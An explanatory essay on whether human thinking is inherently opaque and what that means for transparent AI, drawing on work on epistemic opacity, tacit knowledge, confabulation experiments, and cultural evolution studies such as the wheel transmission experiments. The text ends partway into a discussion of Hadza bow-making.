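# Is human thinking inscrutable by nature, and what would that mean for designing transparent AI?

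## What does it mean to call a mind or a model inscrutable?

A system is inscrutable if people can inspect it and still not understand it. The word comes up most often today in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), because engineers can read every number in a modern AI system and still be unable to say how it reaches its answers. Philosophers and psychologists have long made a similar complaint about the human mind, since people do many things well that they cannot explain. Whether the two complaints are the same, and what the human case implies for the design of machines, depends on who fails to understand what.

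Recognising a face is an ordinary case. In *How many faces do people know?*, Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton (2018) asked 25 students to spend an hour listing people they knew personally and another hour listing famous people, then showed them two photographs each of 3,441 public figures. A face counted as known only if the student recognised it in both photographs, and so had learned the face itself, not just one picture of it. The students recognised between four and five famous faces for every one they had listed. Scaling up the lists accordingly, the researchers estimated that people know about 5,000 faces on average, with everyone they tested between 1,000 and 10,000. They extrapolated a good deal to reach this figure and offer it as an order of magnitude.

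If asked how she tells her aunt from a stranger, one of these students will probably mention a nose or a smile, in terms that would fit thousands of other women. Such descriptions do carry some information. In *Let's talk about faces*, pairs of people described unfamiliar faces to each other and tried to decide whether their photographs showed the same person. They were right 72% of the time, a 10% reduction on what individuals managed when they could see both photographs. But according to *Eyewitness Memory for Person Identification*, witnesses draw on memory for distinctive features when they describe a face, and on non-verbal knowledge of the whole face when they identify one. Describing a face can even make it harder to recognise. *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* recounts an experiment in which Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people 30 seconds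 of a bank robbery on video and had half of them describe the robber. Those who had described him did worse at picking him out of a photo line-up. This evidence is indirect, since the experiments test how well people describe faces, not how well they describe the process of recognising them. It does fit the idea of tacit knowledge, which people show in performance but cannot put into words.

### Three claims and a tension

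Cases like this one are the first step of an argument that has several versions. People deal successfully with systems that none of them can fully describe, such as faces, the grammar of their own language and the institutions they live under. A reductionist model has explicit parts with stated functions, and its author derives the behaviour of the whole from them. Human thinking apparently does not work like that, so people who make this argument call such models "machine-like". Yet they also think the models inside actual machines should be accurate, complete and comprehensible to people.

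Different people hold these claims. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, come close to the claim about people. They argue that human overseers have capacities for judgement that no one can write down as rules, and that if anyone could, programmers would likely have put those capacities into machines already. They still conclude that people of good character and judgement can use opaque machines responsibly, and do not insist on transparent ones. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, discusses the ideal of a "glassbox" AI, which is closer to the insistence on transparency. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, disputes the usual reason for wanting transparency. He argues that people may believe an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, and that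 they can establish its reliability through formal methods, performance tests and the practices of a competent research community, without tracing how it produced the output.

Anyone who holds all three claims is asking machines for something that, by their own account, no mind provides. The claims are in tension, but one can consistently say that people cannot explain their thinking and that machines should be explainable, just as we expect load calculations for a crane but not for a porter. The claims contradict each other only if we add the premise that anything which matches people at tasks like recognising faces must be as hard to describe as people are. Someone who accepts that premise has to give up either the performance or the transparency.

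Human success is also weak evidence that explicit models are "machine-like". People cannot describe how they recognise faces, but the process may still have describable parts that they cannot observe.

### Who cannot see what

Introspective opacity is a mind's inability to report the processes that produce its own judgements. Observer opacity is an outsider's inability to describe how a system works, even with instruments. The student who cannot say how she knows her aunt's face shows introspective opacity, and if a neuroscientist with a scanner cannot explain it either, there is observer opacity too. A system can easily have the first kind without the second. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the patient cannot sense the nerve circuit that kicks the leg, but physiologists can draw it. A pocket calculator cannot report how it works, but its engineers can describe it completely. So even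 strong evidence that people cannot report their thinking leaves open whether science can describe it. The claim that human thinking is inscrutable by nature also requires evidence of observer opacity.

Secrecy is different from inscrutability. A lender can keep even a very simple scoring formula from applicants by guarding it as a trade secret. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish secrecy from readers' lack of training to understand source code, and both from inscrutability, which would remain after full disclosure to experts.

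Much of the philosophical literature starts from a definition that Paul Humphreys devised for computer simulations in science. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know every "epistemically relevant" element of it. The process is essentially opaque if the agent's nature makes knowing them all impossible. One unknown element is enough for plain opacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* notes that the workings of a computer and even the binding of a book are opaque to many people at many times.

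The definition also makes opacity relative. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) concludes from this that a computing system is opaque only to somebody, never in itself, so a program's opacity may be quite different for a developer and a loan applicant. What counts as relevant also varies from person to person. In Humphreys's example, one mathematician regards a step in a proof as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to include.

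Commentators disagree about how strong the word "impossible" is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats essential opacity as different in kind from everyday opacity, an obstacle that no agent of the same nature can overcome. *Solving the Black Box Problem* takes the impossibility to be practical, a matter of limited time, money and computing power. Humphreys's text seems to favour the practical reading. He writes that most simulations are so fast and complex that no person or group can "in practice" reproduce or understand them. He also grants that the opacity between model and application would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now solve only by brute computation. An obstacle that new mathematics would remove is hard to attribute to human nature alone.

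Wood and Rebera distinguish two ways an AI system can be opaque, in practice and in principle. A system is opaque in practice when a competent person could understand any piece of it but there are too many pieces to get through, or when its makers retrain it every few weeks, so that each version is obsolete before anyone has finished reviewing it. It is opaque in principle when no human can understand it at all. They hold that virtually every system that learns from large datasets is opaque in both ways, partly because such a system determines some of its own program, not necessarily with human oversight. Their argument for opacity in practice is convincing, but their argument for opacity in principle is weaker, because people might later work out what a part does even if nobody watched it take shape. Their list of causes also includes mathematics or natural laws that people may not know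 "yet", which sounds like a practical obstacle of uncertain duration.

### What the weights leave out

A neural network is a program in which many adjustable numbers, called weights, do the job of the hand-written rules in ordinary software. In a network that recognises faces, the input is a photograph, represented as a list of brightness values. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those values by its weights, adds the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. Each later layer does the same to the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer produces a score for each name. The weights start out random, so the early scores are useless. During training, the program compares its scores with the correct name, computes the size of the error as a single number L, and works out for every weight w whether a small increase would raise or lower L. It then shifts each weight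 slightly in the direction that reduces the error (w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size) and repeats the process with more photographs. No one specifies which facial features it should use. When training stops, an engineer can print every weight and recompute any answer exactly, but no weight has a stated job, and what each one contributes depends on the others and on the photograph. Humphreys quotes a remark about simulations by the physicist Steven Weinberg that also applies to neural networks: a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and no one would know how to find the turbulence or the temperature in it.

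On Humphreys's definition, whether a network is opaque to an engineer who has all its weights depends on whether the relevant elements include what the weights are for. She can look up any weight, but she may know the purpose of hardly any. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds the definition too narrow and proposes to treat opacity as a disposition to resist understanding as well as knowledge, which handles this case better. Humphreys himself later used the term "representational opacity" for such networks, as *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reports. An analyst can trace a feature that a person chose by hand, but it is difficult to work out how a network constructed its own features or whether they reflect anything that specialists in the field care about. This is relevant to Alvarado's (2021) point in *Explaining Epistemic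 Opacity* that some opacity does not come from the limits of the person looking.

Selbst and Barocas offer a more workable test for models that learn from examples. They call a model inscrutable when its rules are too numerous, complex and entangled for anyone to grasp by inspecting them. To grasp a model, by their standard, a person must at least be able to run it in their head. People can do this when the output rises steadily with the input, but they struggle when it goes up and down, jumps suddenly, or depends on many variables together.

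A model can pass this test and still baffle everyone. Selbst and Barocas borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, in which marketers can tell which style of shoe to advertise to a person from the fruit that person usually eats for breakfast. Anyone could apply this short rule, but no one can say why it should work. Selbst and Barocas call such models nonintuitive rather than counterintuitive, because a counterintuitive result goes against what people expect, and people have no relevant intuition about shoes and fruit. An inscrutable model requires a usable description of its rules, while a nonintuitive one requires an explanation of why the rules are what they are. For that explanation, Selbst and Barocas would look at records of how the developers built the model, including the options they considered and dropped.

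### Four measures and a loan

People who want transparent AI usually want several things at once, and an invented example helps distinguish them. Suppose a bank decides on loans by applying three rules in order. It refuses anyone who has missed a payment in the past year, then refuses anyone whose debts exceed half a year's income, and approves everyone else. These rules are a model of who will repay. A model's accuracy is how well it predicts the thing it models. If the bank tests the rules on 1,000 past borrowers and they give the right prediction for 850, their accuracy is 85%.

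A clerk tells customers that the bank approves anyone who earns more than £40,000. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the system does. If 400 of the 1,000 borrowers earn that much and the rules approve 360 of them, the clerk's explanation has a fidelity of 90% where it applies. Completeness is how much of a system's behaviour a model or explanation covers. Here it is 40%, because the explanation leaves out the other 600 borrowers. If the clerk had said only that the bank refuses people with a missed payment in the past year, the fidelity would have been perfect and the completeness probably much lower.

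A description of a system is comprehensible if a person can follow it and use it to predict or correct the system. The three rules are comprehensible in this sense, since an applicant whom the bank refused because of her debts can work out how much to pay off before she tries again. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) proposes a similar standard, under which a model is intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how changing one input would change the output, and can reliably alter that response. This demands less of the user than running the whole model in their head.

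Suppose next that the bank replaces its rules with a neural network that sorts 900 of the borrowers correctly. The network is more accurate than the rules but much harder to understand. If the bank leaves the three rules on its website as an explanation of the network, someone has to measure their fidelity again by comparing them with the network's decisions. Weld and Bansal argue that a simpler explanation of a complex system inherently differs from the way the system works, so a user cannot be sure that the explanation hides nothing important. Some researchers have gone further and offered proofs that the requirements conflict.

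Accuracy alone can mislead badly. Durán discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify the people in some 1,850 identity photographs as criminals or non-criminals by their facial traits. It was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had picked up some real regularity in the photographs. Durán objects that none of this justifies believing that a particular person is a criminal because of the shape of their mouth.

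Weld and Bansal retell a medical case in which a model was highly accurate on test data but had a serious error, which could be found because the model was comprehensible. Caruana and colleagues trained it to predict a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, using a type of model that lets a doctor view each factor's contribution as a graph. The graph for asthma showed the disease lowering the risk of death, probably because patients with asthma had received prompt and aggressive treatment. The model would have dramatically underestimated the danger to an asthmatic whom nobody had yet treated. Because the error was visible, an expert could remove it by setting the asthma term to zero. The pattern surprised doctors but made sense once explained, so it was not nonintuitive in Selbst and Barocas's sense.

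The four measures apply to people too, though not equally well. Jenkins and colleagues could test which faces their students recognised, and a student's account of how she recognises them may be easy to follow. The account's fidelity is much harder to establish, because that requires independent evidence of what went on in her mind. Unlike a model, she has no weights to inspect, so a psychologist has to test fidelity indirectly, for instance by changing what influences her judgement and checking whether her explanation changes too.

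## How much of their own thinking can people report?

People can report some of their thinking accurately and some of it not at all, and the dispute is over how much they can report. The best-known case that a large share is unreportable comes from Michael Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962). His first example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist knows how to ride, so she must know how to perform the many small muscular acts that riding consists of, yet she cannot say what they are. She may even have an entirely wrong idea of how she keeps her balance and still ride without difficulty.

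He thought the same was true of anyone who identifies things by their look, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, a taxonomist placing a new insect, or anyone recognising a friend's face. Witnesses could assemble a likeness from the British police's slide file of 550 facial characteristics, but the picture was still only one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of his suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

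Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A blind man feeling his way with a stick has focal awareness of the objects it touches and subsidiary awareness of the pressure in his palm, which he relies on without noticing it much for its own sake. Nobody can fully attend to something and rely on it in this way at the same time, so a pianist who concentrates on her fingers can bring herself to a halt. On this view, people cannot describe the components of a skill because they know them only by relying on them. The components need not be unconscious. A skier racing down a slope is intensely aware of controlling his whole body but still cannot state the principles that keep him upright.

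Someone else can often state the rules that a skilled person follows but can't report. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) gives a rule for staying on a bicycle: a rider who has tipped by an angle a while moving at speed v must steer into a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/a. In slightly simplified physics, a curve of radius r requires a sideways acceleration of v²/r, and a small lean of a radians supplies about g·a, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Setting the two equal gives r ≈ v²/(g·a). A rider who tips by about six degrees (0.1 radians) needs a curve with a radius of roughly 25 metres at 5 metres per second, and roughly 100 metres at 10 metres per second. No one learns to ride by doing this calculation, and Polanyi concluded that the formula is useless to a rider who does not also know it tacitly.

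That is surely right, but it concerns how much a description can help the person performing the skill. The formula suggests that outsiders can describe at least part of the skill, so the cyclist, like the patient with the knee reflex, shows introspective opacity without much observer opacity. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but insisted that they are always incomplete, because nobody acquires a skill just by learning its fragments. This seems a poor test of completeness, since a description of a process such as digestion can be complete without carrying out that process.

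Polanyi argued that teachers can pass on skills they cannot fully describe, because the pupil discovers by her own effort whatever the teacher could not put into words. Afterwards, she cannot put it into words either. He also argued that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. Someone who memorizes a driving manual without ever having seen a car still has to find out which objects the words refer to and how to use them, and a second manual explaining the first would raise the same problem. The argument shows that some of a rule-follower's competence always goes unstated, though any particular piece of it might still be possible to state.

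As support, Polanyi cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting a shock after those syllables, but could not identify them when asked. He also cited an experiment in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters could observe the twitch by amplifying the current in the muscle a million times.

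### Stockings, faces and a shovel

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes people who explain their own choices fluently but wrongly. Posing as consumer researchers, the experimenters asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked directly. The researchers had discovered the effect by accident, after failing to manipulate the smell of the garments, and they also found it in a study of 378 people who judged four different nightgowns.

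In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The researchers hoped that this pair would make them think of Tide. Across eight such cues, learning the pairs doubled the average frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When asked directly, about a third said that the words had probably affected them, but these reports did not match the actual effect. No one reported an influence for some target words, while for others far more people reported one than the cues could have influenced.

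Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer the causes of their judgements from general ideas about what usually causes what, rather than observing those causes. In a fairly direct test, they gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby, and left a description of the baby's messy crib out of some copies. The omission made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. The other readers then saw the description and predicted almost exactly the same effect. Since they gave this answer without having read the description in the passage, those who had read it there were probably not basing their answer on that experience either.

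The two psychologists were more careful than their reputation suggests. They said they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they guessed no better than their participants which influences would work. They granted that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that students may have been right to think something else mattered more than the word pairs. They limited their claim to answers given seconds or minutes after the event, and they had not interrupted people mid-thought or trained them to observe themselves. They also accepted that people are often right about their reasons when the real cause is easy to notice and plausible, but they thought an outsider with the same common sense would be right too.

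Experiments like the one with Tide are also limited because they compare groups. No one can tell which students would have said "Tide" anyway, so any one student's explanation might be true. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, on some rounds, asked them to explain their choice. On three rounds, he used a hidden card to hand over the face the participant had just rejected.

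Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Including everyone who claimed afterwards to have spotted something, the figure was no more than 26%. People noticed more often if they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Most participants then explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. A man who had chosen a blonde woman but was then shown a dark-haired one might say he had chosen her for her dark hair. This is confabulation, a sincere but false explanation of one's own behaviour. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between these and the other explanations. When the researchers described such a trick to people who had missed every switch, 84% said they would have noticed it.

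So the detail and confidence of an explanation are weak evidence that it is true. Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical reading, that confabulation is the norm and truthful reporting has to be proved, but their experiment cannot establish this. Someone comparing two strangers' faces has little at stake, and the researchers had no doubt that most participants would have caught the switches if told to look for them. Some explanations also described the face originally chosen. One participant, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said he had chosen her because she smiled. However, according to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many people also miss switches in financial decisions, even when experimenters take account of attention, engagement and social pressure.

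Some striking confabulations come from patients whose surgeons cut the fibres connecting the two halves of the brain to control severe epilepsy. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleague Joseph LeDoux described one such patient, P.S., in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They flashed a picture of a chicken claw to the left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, and a snow scene to the right half, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. The left half had not seen the snow, but P.S. explained without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The experimenters could be confident that he was wrong because they had supplied the snow scene. It is uncertain how far this applies to people whose brain halves are connected, since P.S. lacked information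 that most people's speech centres would have received.

Experts tend to leave things out, which is a different failure from making things up. In *Academic Medicine*, Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014) described three surgeons teaching an emergency operation to open an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared what the surgeons said with a list of steps compiled from detailed interviews. On average, the surgeons omitted about half of the physical actions and nearly three-quarters of the decisions. These figures are rough because the study included only three surgeons and the list had only five decisions. Structured questioning recovered some of the missing steps, so the surgeons could put at least part of this knowledge into words when asked the right questions.

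### When people get it right

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that psychologists had obtained inaccurate reports by asking for information that people never had. In their model, people can report what they are attending to while they attend to it. Suppose a woman thinks aloud while multiplying 17 by 6 in her head. She may say "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two", and the first two numbers are real intermediate results. If someone asks how she knew that seven sixes are forty-two, she will probably say that she just knew. She retrieved the number from memory in a single step, so there were no intermediate steps for her to notice.

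People's reports get worse the further a question is from what they were attending to. Someone thinking in images has to put them into words, which takes extra work but need not distort them much. People asked about their motives may have to infer them, because in many activities they do not attend to their motives at all. Delay also makes reports worse. Experimenters often wait until people have finished a long series of problems before asking how they did them, so people have to piece together a general answer from whatever they remember. Practice also makes reporting harder, because familiar steps become automatic and leave fewer intermediate results to report. That would explain why the surgeons left out so many decisions.

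Ericsson and Simon held that people's reports of their thinking should be checked against other evidence. A woman who says she solved a puzzle by breaking it into smaller goals may be guessing. But if she names the goals, and they suit the puzzle and fit other evidence about how she solved it, it is hard to see how she could have produced them without remembering the steps. Even good reports have gaps. Thomson, van Stein and colleagues (2023), in *The Opaque Nature of Intelligence and the Pursuit of Explainable AI*, point out that people may hide their motives, that voicing one's thoughts feels unnatural in some cultures, and that nobody can talk fast enough to cover everything that goes on in a demanding task.

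This account is easier to reconcile with the stocking study than it may seem, because the shoppers had no reason to attend to position and could only fall back on common sense when interviewers asked about it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further and disputes that the study tested introspection of decision-making at all. It argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a mental process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that shoppers might have a habit of holding off on the garments they see early and favouring the later ones. A shopper who did that might truthfully report that she compared the pairs and the last one struck her as best, without knowing why it did. This is a fair defence of her honesty, and perhaps of her introspection, but her report would still not explain why she chose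 that pair.

*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) reviewed several other bodies of research on unconscious influence and argued that experimenters had often measured awareness badly. A proper test has to come soon after the decision, be sensitive enough to pick up what the person knows, and ask about the information that really drove the choice. If a participant relies on one feature of a problem and the experimenter asks her about another, her "no" does not show that the influence was unconscious. Some commentators agreed that research had not established an intelligent unconscious that makes decisions for people, but warned against concluding that unconscious influences on decisions never occur. Their caution seems right, because a badly designed test of awareness cannot prove that people were aware.

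One popular theory held that people choose better among complicated options if they stop thinking about them for a while. In the usual experiment, participants pick the best of several cars or apartments, either after deliberating or after a distracting task. In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) statistically analyzed the published data and ran a large new experiment, which, according to Scientific American, they designed to give the effect its best chance of appearing. The effect did not appear, and they conclude in the abstract that the claim has no reliable support. This removes one reason to believe that people think best unconsciously. It does not directly show whether people can describe their own thinking, since a person may deliberate carefully and still misreport what decided their choice.

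To test whether people can report what tipped a choice, researchers need a measure that does not depend on the person's word. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Adam Morris and colleagues (2025) had people make many choices between options that differed in several respects. Flats, for example, differ in rent, size and distance from work. In a simple model, each flat gets a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, where each x is the flat's value on one attribute and each w is the weight the person gives that attribute. The person tends to choose the flat with the higher score. If her choices change sharply with rent and hardly at all with size, her weight for rent must be large and her weight for size small, whatever she says. The researchers could therefore estimate the weights from people's choices and compare them with the weights people reported.

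They found considerable agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people have almost no access to how they choose. Knowing what people generally want from a flat would not tell a particular woman that she cares unusually little about size. She might have worked that out by remembering her own choices, as an observer could, so the result does not prove that she observed the process directly. The task also made accurate reporting easier, because the attributes were in plain view and were plausible reasons for choosing. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected people to do better under those conditions than they did with the stockings.

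### What people report well, badly or not at all

People are best at reporting what they have in mind as they speak, such as the intermediate results of a sum, the options they are weighing or a rule they are deliberately following. They can apparently also say roughly how much weight they give to each familiar attribute in front of them. These reports are more trustworthy when they are immediate and specific, and less so when the task has become routine.

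People are much worse at identifying influences that they did not notice or would not think of as influences. The social psychologists Latané and Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other bystanders are present, but their participants denied that the others had affected them, however the researchers asked. Nisbett and Wilson got people to reverse cause and effect. They showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most students who saw the cold version found his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating. They insisted that they disliked him because of these traits, when in fact his coldness had made the traits irritating to them.

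People can also fail to notice that their opinions have changed. In an experiment by Bem and McConnell, students wrote essays against their own opinions and shifted towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

People mostly cannot report how they perceive, recall or control their movements, at least while these processes work normally. Someone who remembers his mother's maiden name cannot say how he recalled it, and Nisbett and Wilson say it would be absurd to ask people how much they relied on converging parallel lines when judging depth. When asked such questions, people usually admit that they do not know. A psychologist can still find out what converging lines contribute by changing the lines in a picture and measuring how the viewer's judgements of depth change.

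## How do people succeed with systems that nobody can fully describe?

People judge depth well without knowing how they do it. Societies seem to do something similar when they build airliners, trade in world markets and speak languages, since no one could fully describe any of these. But the full description is missing for different reasons in different cases, and those reasons affect how much an outsider could find out. These successes alone therefore don't show that people cope well with inscrutable systems.

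### Airliners, markets and grammars

An airliner is too big for any one engineer to understand in detail. The engineer who designs an engine's fuel pump knows how its seals and bearings work. The engine designers only need to know how much fuel the pump delivers and at what pressure, and the wing designers only need to know its size, weight and heat output. Each team relies on short specifications of the other teams' parts and can redesign its own part as long as it still meets its specification. Programmers build large programs in much the same way. One programmer writes a routine that sorts names, and hundreds of others use it without reading its code.

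Someone can explain almost any part of the aircraft, so an investigator who wants to know why a pump failed can ask the person who understands that pump. This arrangement works badly for effects that nobody thought to specify. If the pump's vibration slowly loosens a nearby bracket, the bracket may fail even though every team fully understood its own part.

In *I, Pencil*, Leonard Read claimed that no one on earth knows how to make a pencil. He chose the pencil over the car or the aeroplane because it seems so simple. The claim would also be true of an airliner, but an airliner has a chief designer and a parts list. Nobody is in charge of all the loggers, miners and shippers whose work goes into a pencil, and most of them don't know they are helping to make one.

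*The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), explained how people fit their plans together when each knows different things. An economy relies heavily on knowledge of passing local circumstances. One man knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and another knows of a machine standing idle. Hayek thought that a central planner could never use this knowledge directly, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may matter for a decision.

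Hayek's example was tin. Suppose a mine closes, and the price a firm pays to coat a thousand food cans with tin rises from £20 to £24 (the sums here are invented). Lacquer would cost £22, so the firm switches, leaving more tin for makers of solder, who have no good substitute. The extra demand raises the price of lacquer, and some of its other users look for something cheaper. Hardly any of these people know about the mine. They would have done the same if someone had found a new use for tin, and Hayek considered it very significant that the cause makes no difference to them. He compared them to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. He also admitted that their adjustments are probably never perfect.

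Markets are not especially mysterious, at least in outline, since Hayek could explain how they work in a few pages. But nobody can gather all the data. An economist may understand exactly why people use less tin when its price rises and still be unable to say which firms will stop using it. A market is therefore a poor example of an inscrutable system, because most of what the economist lacks is information she has no way to inspect.

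Grammar is a better example, because speakers can examine every sentence they produce and still not know the rules. English speakers who insert a swear word into another word say "abso-bloody-lutely" but not "absolute-bloody-ly". If asked why, they will probably say that the second one sounds wrong. Linguists have found that the extra word goes just before a stressed syllable, which also explains "fan-bloody-tastic". No linguist has written a complete grammar of any language, but they can work out single rules like this one, much as Polanyi could write down the rule cyclists follow.

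Traditional cooks can also rely on methods they do not fully understand. Bitter varieties of manioc, or cassava, a starchy root, release cyanide when cut or crushed. People in the Amazon make them safe by a long sequence of steps that includes grating, washing and cooking. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* reports the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that people have passed on such methods for generations without understanding the reasons for various steps. Unlike the cyclist who cannot say how she keeps her balance, these cooks can tell their daughters exactly what to do, even though they cannot explain what each step is for.

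### A wheel that got faster

Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes two rival hypotheses about how people develop such methods. The "cognitive niche" hypothesis is that people invent and refine techniques within a lifetime because they understand causes and effects. According to the "cultural niche" hypothesis, improvements often accumulate over generations among people who do not know why they work.

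In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the second hypothesis with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allowed 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. One of the two things that determined its speed was its moment of inertia, a measure of how hard it is to set something spinning. Each weight contributes its mass times the square of its distance from the axle, so halving that distance cuts its contribution to a quarter. In simplified physics, a balanced wheel of mass m that has descended a height h has a speed v given by v² = 2gh/(1 + I/mr²), where I is the moment of inertia, r is the radius of the axle it rolls on and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A smaller I makes the wheel faster.

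The other factor was the centre of mass. A wheel with its top and right-hand weights further out than the others is unbalanced, so gravity helps to start it turning. But moving weights outwards also increases the moment of inertia, so the best wheel was a compromise between the two effects.

The researchers arranged French university students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and saw the wheel's speed after every one. Everyone except the first person in a chain could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. The researchers paid each student according to how well that student and their successors did, so students had a reason to pass on good arrangements.

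After the five attempts, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Five pairs tested their understanding of inertia and five their understanding of the centre of mass.

On their last attempts, students at the start of a chain produced wheels with an average speed of 123.6 metres per hour. By the fifth generation the average was 145.7, so four handovers had closed more than two-thirds of the gap to the maximum of about 154. But the students' measured understanding had not improved. The average test score was 4.60 out of ten in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth, and guessing would have earned about 3.3.

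In another 14 chains, the students could also write their successor a short theory of what made the wheel fast. The wheels got faster at a similar rate, and the theories made little difference to test scores except for a slight advantage in the last generation. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors. Fifteen inherited a theory about inertia and mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They scored better on inertia than students with no theory, but worse on the centre of mass. Seventeen inherited a theory about the centre of mass, and their scores showed the opposite pattern. A partly correct explanation apparently stopped people from exploring what it left out.

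### How little did they understand?

Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved in the study, praised the experiment but disputed what it implied. He said in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that an imperfect understanding of technology is still some understanding, and that the students had avoided arrangements that were bad in every respect. Derex's data support him. The students tended to put the centre of mass either in the middle of the wheel or in the upper right, where it helps, so they had some useful intuitions about where to put it.

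A team in Lyon suspected that the test was at fault. One member recalls in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that "no difference" was never the right answer. Students who assumed that each of the three answers would be correct equally often might have chosen it a third of the time. So Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) repeated part of the experiment in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*. They used longer tests without that option and added a control group who had never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed.

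The objection is fair, but it cannot explain the whole disagreement. An option that is always wrong should lower scores in the first generation as well as the fifth, so it would not turn rising scores into flat ones by itself. But it could make a small rise harder to detect, especially in a test with only ten questions.

In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment a third time, with 90 participants in Gothenburg. The wheels got faster again. Scores on the ten pairs rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed. But when the researchers graded the written theories from 0 to 4, they found that the theories had improved over the first four generations and that better theories were associated with faster wheels. The fifth generation wrote worse theories, probably because they knew nobody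 would read them. The researchers concluded that the original test was flawed because it asked people to compare wheels when they had practised building them.

Better theories and faster wheels may both have come from what people inherited, so this correlation does not prove that understanding made the wheels faster. It does suggest that a multiple-choice test can miss things people know. Högberg and colleagues also doubt that the experiment reveals much about human prehistory. The participants moved the weights with a computer, and some did not notice at first that there was a real wheel in front of them.

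The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Derex and his colleagues accept that reasoning plays some part. Osiurak and Reynaud (2020), replying to critics of their theory that "technical reasoning" drives technological progress, said that such reasoning does not make people omniscient and that they had not played down social learning. The two sides still disagree about whether a technique can improve when understanding does not. The three experiments do not settle this, but people did not need a full understanding of the wheel to make it much faster in any of them.

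Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied bow-making among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. According to Arizona State University, Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers aged 15 to 77 and asked them to predict how small changes to a bow would affect arrow speed or noise. One question concerned brace height, the distance between the string and the inside of the bow. Raising it generally slows the arrow because the string pushes it over a shorter distance.

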